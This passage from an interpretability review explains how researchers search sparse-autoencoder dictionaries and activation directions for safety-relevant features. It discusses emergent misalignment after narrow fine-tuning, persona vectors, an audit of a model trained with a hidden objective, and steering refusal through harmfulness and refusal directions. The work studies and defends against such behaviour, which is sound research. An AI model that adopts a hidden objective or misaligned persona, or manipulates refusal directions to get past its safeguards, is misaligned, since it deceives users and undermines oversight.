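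*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the broader objection that dictionary learning may not be able to find a feature chosen in advance, or all the features for a subject such as safety. It also warns against naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. It estimates by eye, from a published graph, that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. A researcher who reads only the top-activating texts for each neighbouring feature can therefore overestimate how specific those features are.

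### Families of features

Researchers can also cluster the whole dictionary by decoder similarity and examine each cluster. An informal experiment did this for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B using HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats the rest as noise. Some clusters were easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern", and another contained days of the week and "yesterday". A third contained five features for different uses of the word "side", so closeness there reflected a shared word more than a shared meaning.

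HDBSCAN left more than 90% of features without a family at every layer of Gemma, and about 65% even at the best layer of GPT-2. A safety search confined to the families would miss all of these features.

Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which puts every feature in a group. They compared the geometry with five measures of how often features occur together, and all five recovered the mathematics-and-code lobe. However, that lobe covers roughly half the dictionary and is far too broad for finding features related to deception. Clustering thus trades off small families that leave out most features against large ones that are too general to be useful.

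### Precision, recall and absence

Here is an invented example. A dictionary has 1,000,000 features, of which 200 are relevant to deception. A researcher reads the 100 nearest neighbours of a known deception feature and finds that 30 are relevant. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{precision} &= \frac{30}{100} = 30\%,\\[4pt]
\text{recall} &= \frac{30}{200} = 15\%,\\[4pt]
\text{enrichment over chance} &= \frac{30/100}{200/1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}500.
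\end{aligned}
$$

Precision is the share of the list that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant features that the list contains. Reading 100 random features would turn up only 0.02 relevant ones on average, so this search is an excellent way to find relevant features. But 170 relevant features remain among the 999,900 unread ones, a share of 0.017%, which is only slightly lower than the 0.020% in the dictionary as a whole.

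In practice, the researcher would know the precision but not the recall, because they wouldn't know that the total is 200. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the remaining 170 by randomly sampling the other features, they would have to read about 17,500 of them.

A second search by a different method gives an estimate with less work. Suppose a search by activity finds 40 relevant features, six of which were among the 30 on the first list. The first search then seems to have found 6/40, or 15%, of the relevant features, which implies a total of 30/0.15 = 200. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easily found features.

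An empty list is even less informative. If each relevant feature had an independent 15% chance of being among the 100 nearest, a search for one relevant feature would miss it 85% of the time, and a search for five would miss all of them 44% of the time. Real features are not independent, and a search can miss a whole group of related features if they lie elsewhere in the space.

The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining other features.

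SAEs trained from different seeds also learn partly different features, so even reading every feature in one dictionary would not show that the model lacks a concept.

### Misalignment directions from separate fine-tunings

Some of the best evidence that safety-relevant directions lie close together comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted mean-difference directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

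Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how far this result extends. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on a wider range of data. They used one dataset to give a model odd aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some chat datasets as code without changing their content.

| Model | Datasets | Average cosine | Range over layers |
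|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
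| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In these comparisons, format affects how close two directions are more than subject does. The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences are closer than those for the same medical advice in two formats, even though the two subjects have little in common.

Ablating the different directions in Olmo also had different effects. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, whereas ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

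As the near-zero cosine implied, the insecure-code direction was not a substitute for the medical direction. But the cosine gave no reason to expect the rate to more than triple, since the ablation leaves at least 99% of the medical direction's squared length in place. Li, Dai and colleagues don't report ablating a random direction, so general disruption may explain part of the increase. They also don't report ablating the financial direction in the medical model. That would have been a better test of whether close misalignment directions are interchangeable, because those two directions have a cosine of 0.77.

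*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some evidence that directions close to each other share a function. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted its activations in nearly the same direction each time. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model's weights.

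Nadaf measured how much higher a model's log-probability was for misaligned answers than for aligned ones, in nats (natural-log units). Training on financial advice raised this margin by 51 nats on medical questions, but training on medical advice raised it by only 11 nats on financial ones. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

All three of Nadaf's datasets consist of advice, the format in which Li, Dai and colleagues also found high cosines. Both studies therefore found that misalignment directions converge when the datasets are similar. They give little reason to expect that a search near one of these directions would find the direction for insecure code.

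### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a mean-difference direction for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract one automatically from a written description of the trait and use it to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

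Persona vectors might explain why separate fine-tunings converge. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared activations under "evil" and "kind" system prompts and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly. If the model already has a direction for behaving badly, many kinds of bad training data could push it in that direction.

Nadaf tested this idea by extracting persona directions before any fine-tuning. The model read the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's information about the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than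 0.001 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then intervened on the directions the subspaces shared. Fine-tuning normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered this rate to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no such effect.

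This is strong causal evidence, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The intervention may have prevented it from playing a bad adviser of any kind. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. All these results come from one model.

The overlap alone would not have identified these directions as important for safety, because directions for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so the two subspaces are largely distinct.

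Li, Dai and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each test prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

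The −0.73 correlation overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Distance also failed to predict finer differences. When the researchers paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, distance's correlation with harmfulness was between −0.23 and 0.07.

Their results are compatible with Nadaf's. Fine-tuning could act through existing persona directions, and a prompt could activate those directions more strongly the more it resembles the training data. Neither study tests this combined explanation.

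### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, even though models mostly refuse requests that are harmful. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting added after the request.

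Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

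Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction produces words of refusal. The second conclusion is less certain, because adding the refusal direction on a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and the direction may just promote the word "No" whatever the model's judgement. Either way, the two directions had opposite effects on this task, although someone who measured only refusals would have thought them interchangeable.

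The angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that their cosine similarity in Llama 3.1 8B peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the later layers, where the two directions became nearly perpendicular. The paper found a similar structure in five model families. A search that starts from the refusal direction might therefore find harmfulness at layer 12 but miss it at layer 27.

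*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A researcher who searches near the direction for one kind of harm could therefore miss another kind, even though the refusal directions for both are similar.

### Searches that do not start from closeness

Researchers can also rank features by when they are active, how they affect the output, or how fine-tuning changes them. The table shows what each ranking requires and what it is likely to miss.

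| Rank features by | Requires | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity to a seed | One known feature | Relevant features elsewhere in the space |
| Activity on labelled examples | Texts with and without the concept | Features that can produce the behaviour but are inactive on those texts |
| Effect on the output | A measurable output | Features that matter only in other contexts |
| Change after fine-tuning | Two versions of a model | Features that both versions use equally |

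**Activity on labelled examples.** This kind of search has worked in an audit. Li, Michaud and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to identify it. One team succeeded quickly by looking at the SAE features that were active when prompts brought out potentially concerning behaviour, then reading the training texts that also activated those features.

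Templeton and colleagues compared sets of prompts because they found that the most active features often reflect punctuation or individual words. A few examples were sometimes enough to find a useful feature. When they instead subtracted average activations on the same examples, they could not interpret the resulting directions, which mostly failed to steer the model as expected. They limited this finding to cases with only a few examples and left open whether the features' advantage matters in practice.

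A deeper limitation is that a feature's activity may not match its effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes a distinction that Arad and colleagues (2025) draw between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Selecting features by activity alone can miss some that would produce the desired change. For example, a feature that is active on discussions of deception might help detect the topic without helping to reduce deceptive answers.

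**Effect on the output.** Ablating every active feature requires a run of the model for each one, so Templeton and colleagues first estimated the effects with a method called attribution. If $g$ is the gradient of the difference between two next-token scores, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$f_j(x)\,g^\top d_j.$$

Attribution also measures how closely directions align, but it compares a feature's direction with the direction that changes the output instead of with another feature's direction. It also accounts for how active the feature is.

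The researchers tried this on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effect when ablated, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The feature for California, which the model needed for the answer, ranked 97th by activity. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked".

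For safety-relevant concepts, the main difficulty is choosing which output to measure. Attribution found that a general harm-related feature contributed to the word "cannot" in a refusal to explain how to make an illegal drug. But deception rarely depends on a single word, and an estimate from one prompt may not apply to another.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. They found "misaligned persona" features, including some for toxicity and sarcasm, and could change the misaligned behaviour by steering with them.

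In a partial replication, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and subtracted each original model's average activation from that of its fine-tuned version. From a dictionary of 131,072 features, they kept the 200 whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with this difference. They read the texts that most strongly activated each feature and used the features to steer the models. In Llama, the 200 included features for an evil persona and for psychological manipulation. Ablating ten selected features in a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers in each model but didn't eliminate them.

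The replication also ranked features by decoder similarity, but it compared them with a measured change in the model instead of a known feature. This makes it easier to find features whose labels have no obvious connection to the seed. In Llama, for instance, the replication found a feature for requests for nonsense.

However, a change after fine-tuning is not specific to misalignment, since many of the selected features also became stronger, though less so, after training on good medical advice. The method also requires a version of the model that already misbehaves, which a researcher looking for an unknown problem may not have.

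### Which search works best?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared these four rankings directly. In a fair comparison, researchers would use the same dictionary and safety concept for every ranking, read the same number of candidates from each, and test them all with the same interventions. Because no one has a complete list of the relevant features, they would have to estimate recall from how much the four sets of candidates overlap.

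The most relevant comparison of cosine rankings concerns links between layers rather than safety. In Droste and colleagues' test on Gemma-3-4B, ranking by the cosine between the update and the target recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, while ranking by the cosine between the earlier layer's feature and the target recovered only 13.8%. How well a cosine search works can therefore depend heavily on which two directions the researcher compares.
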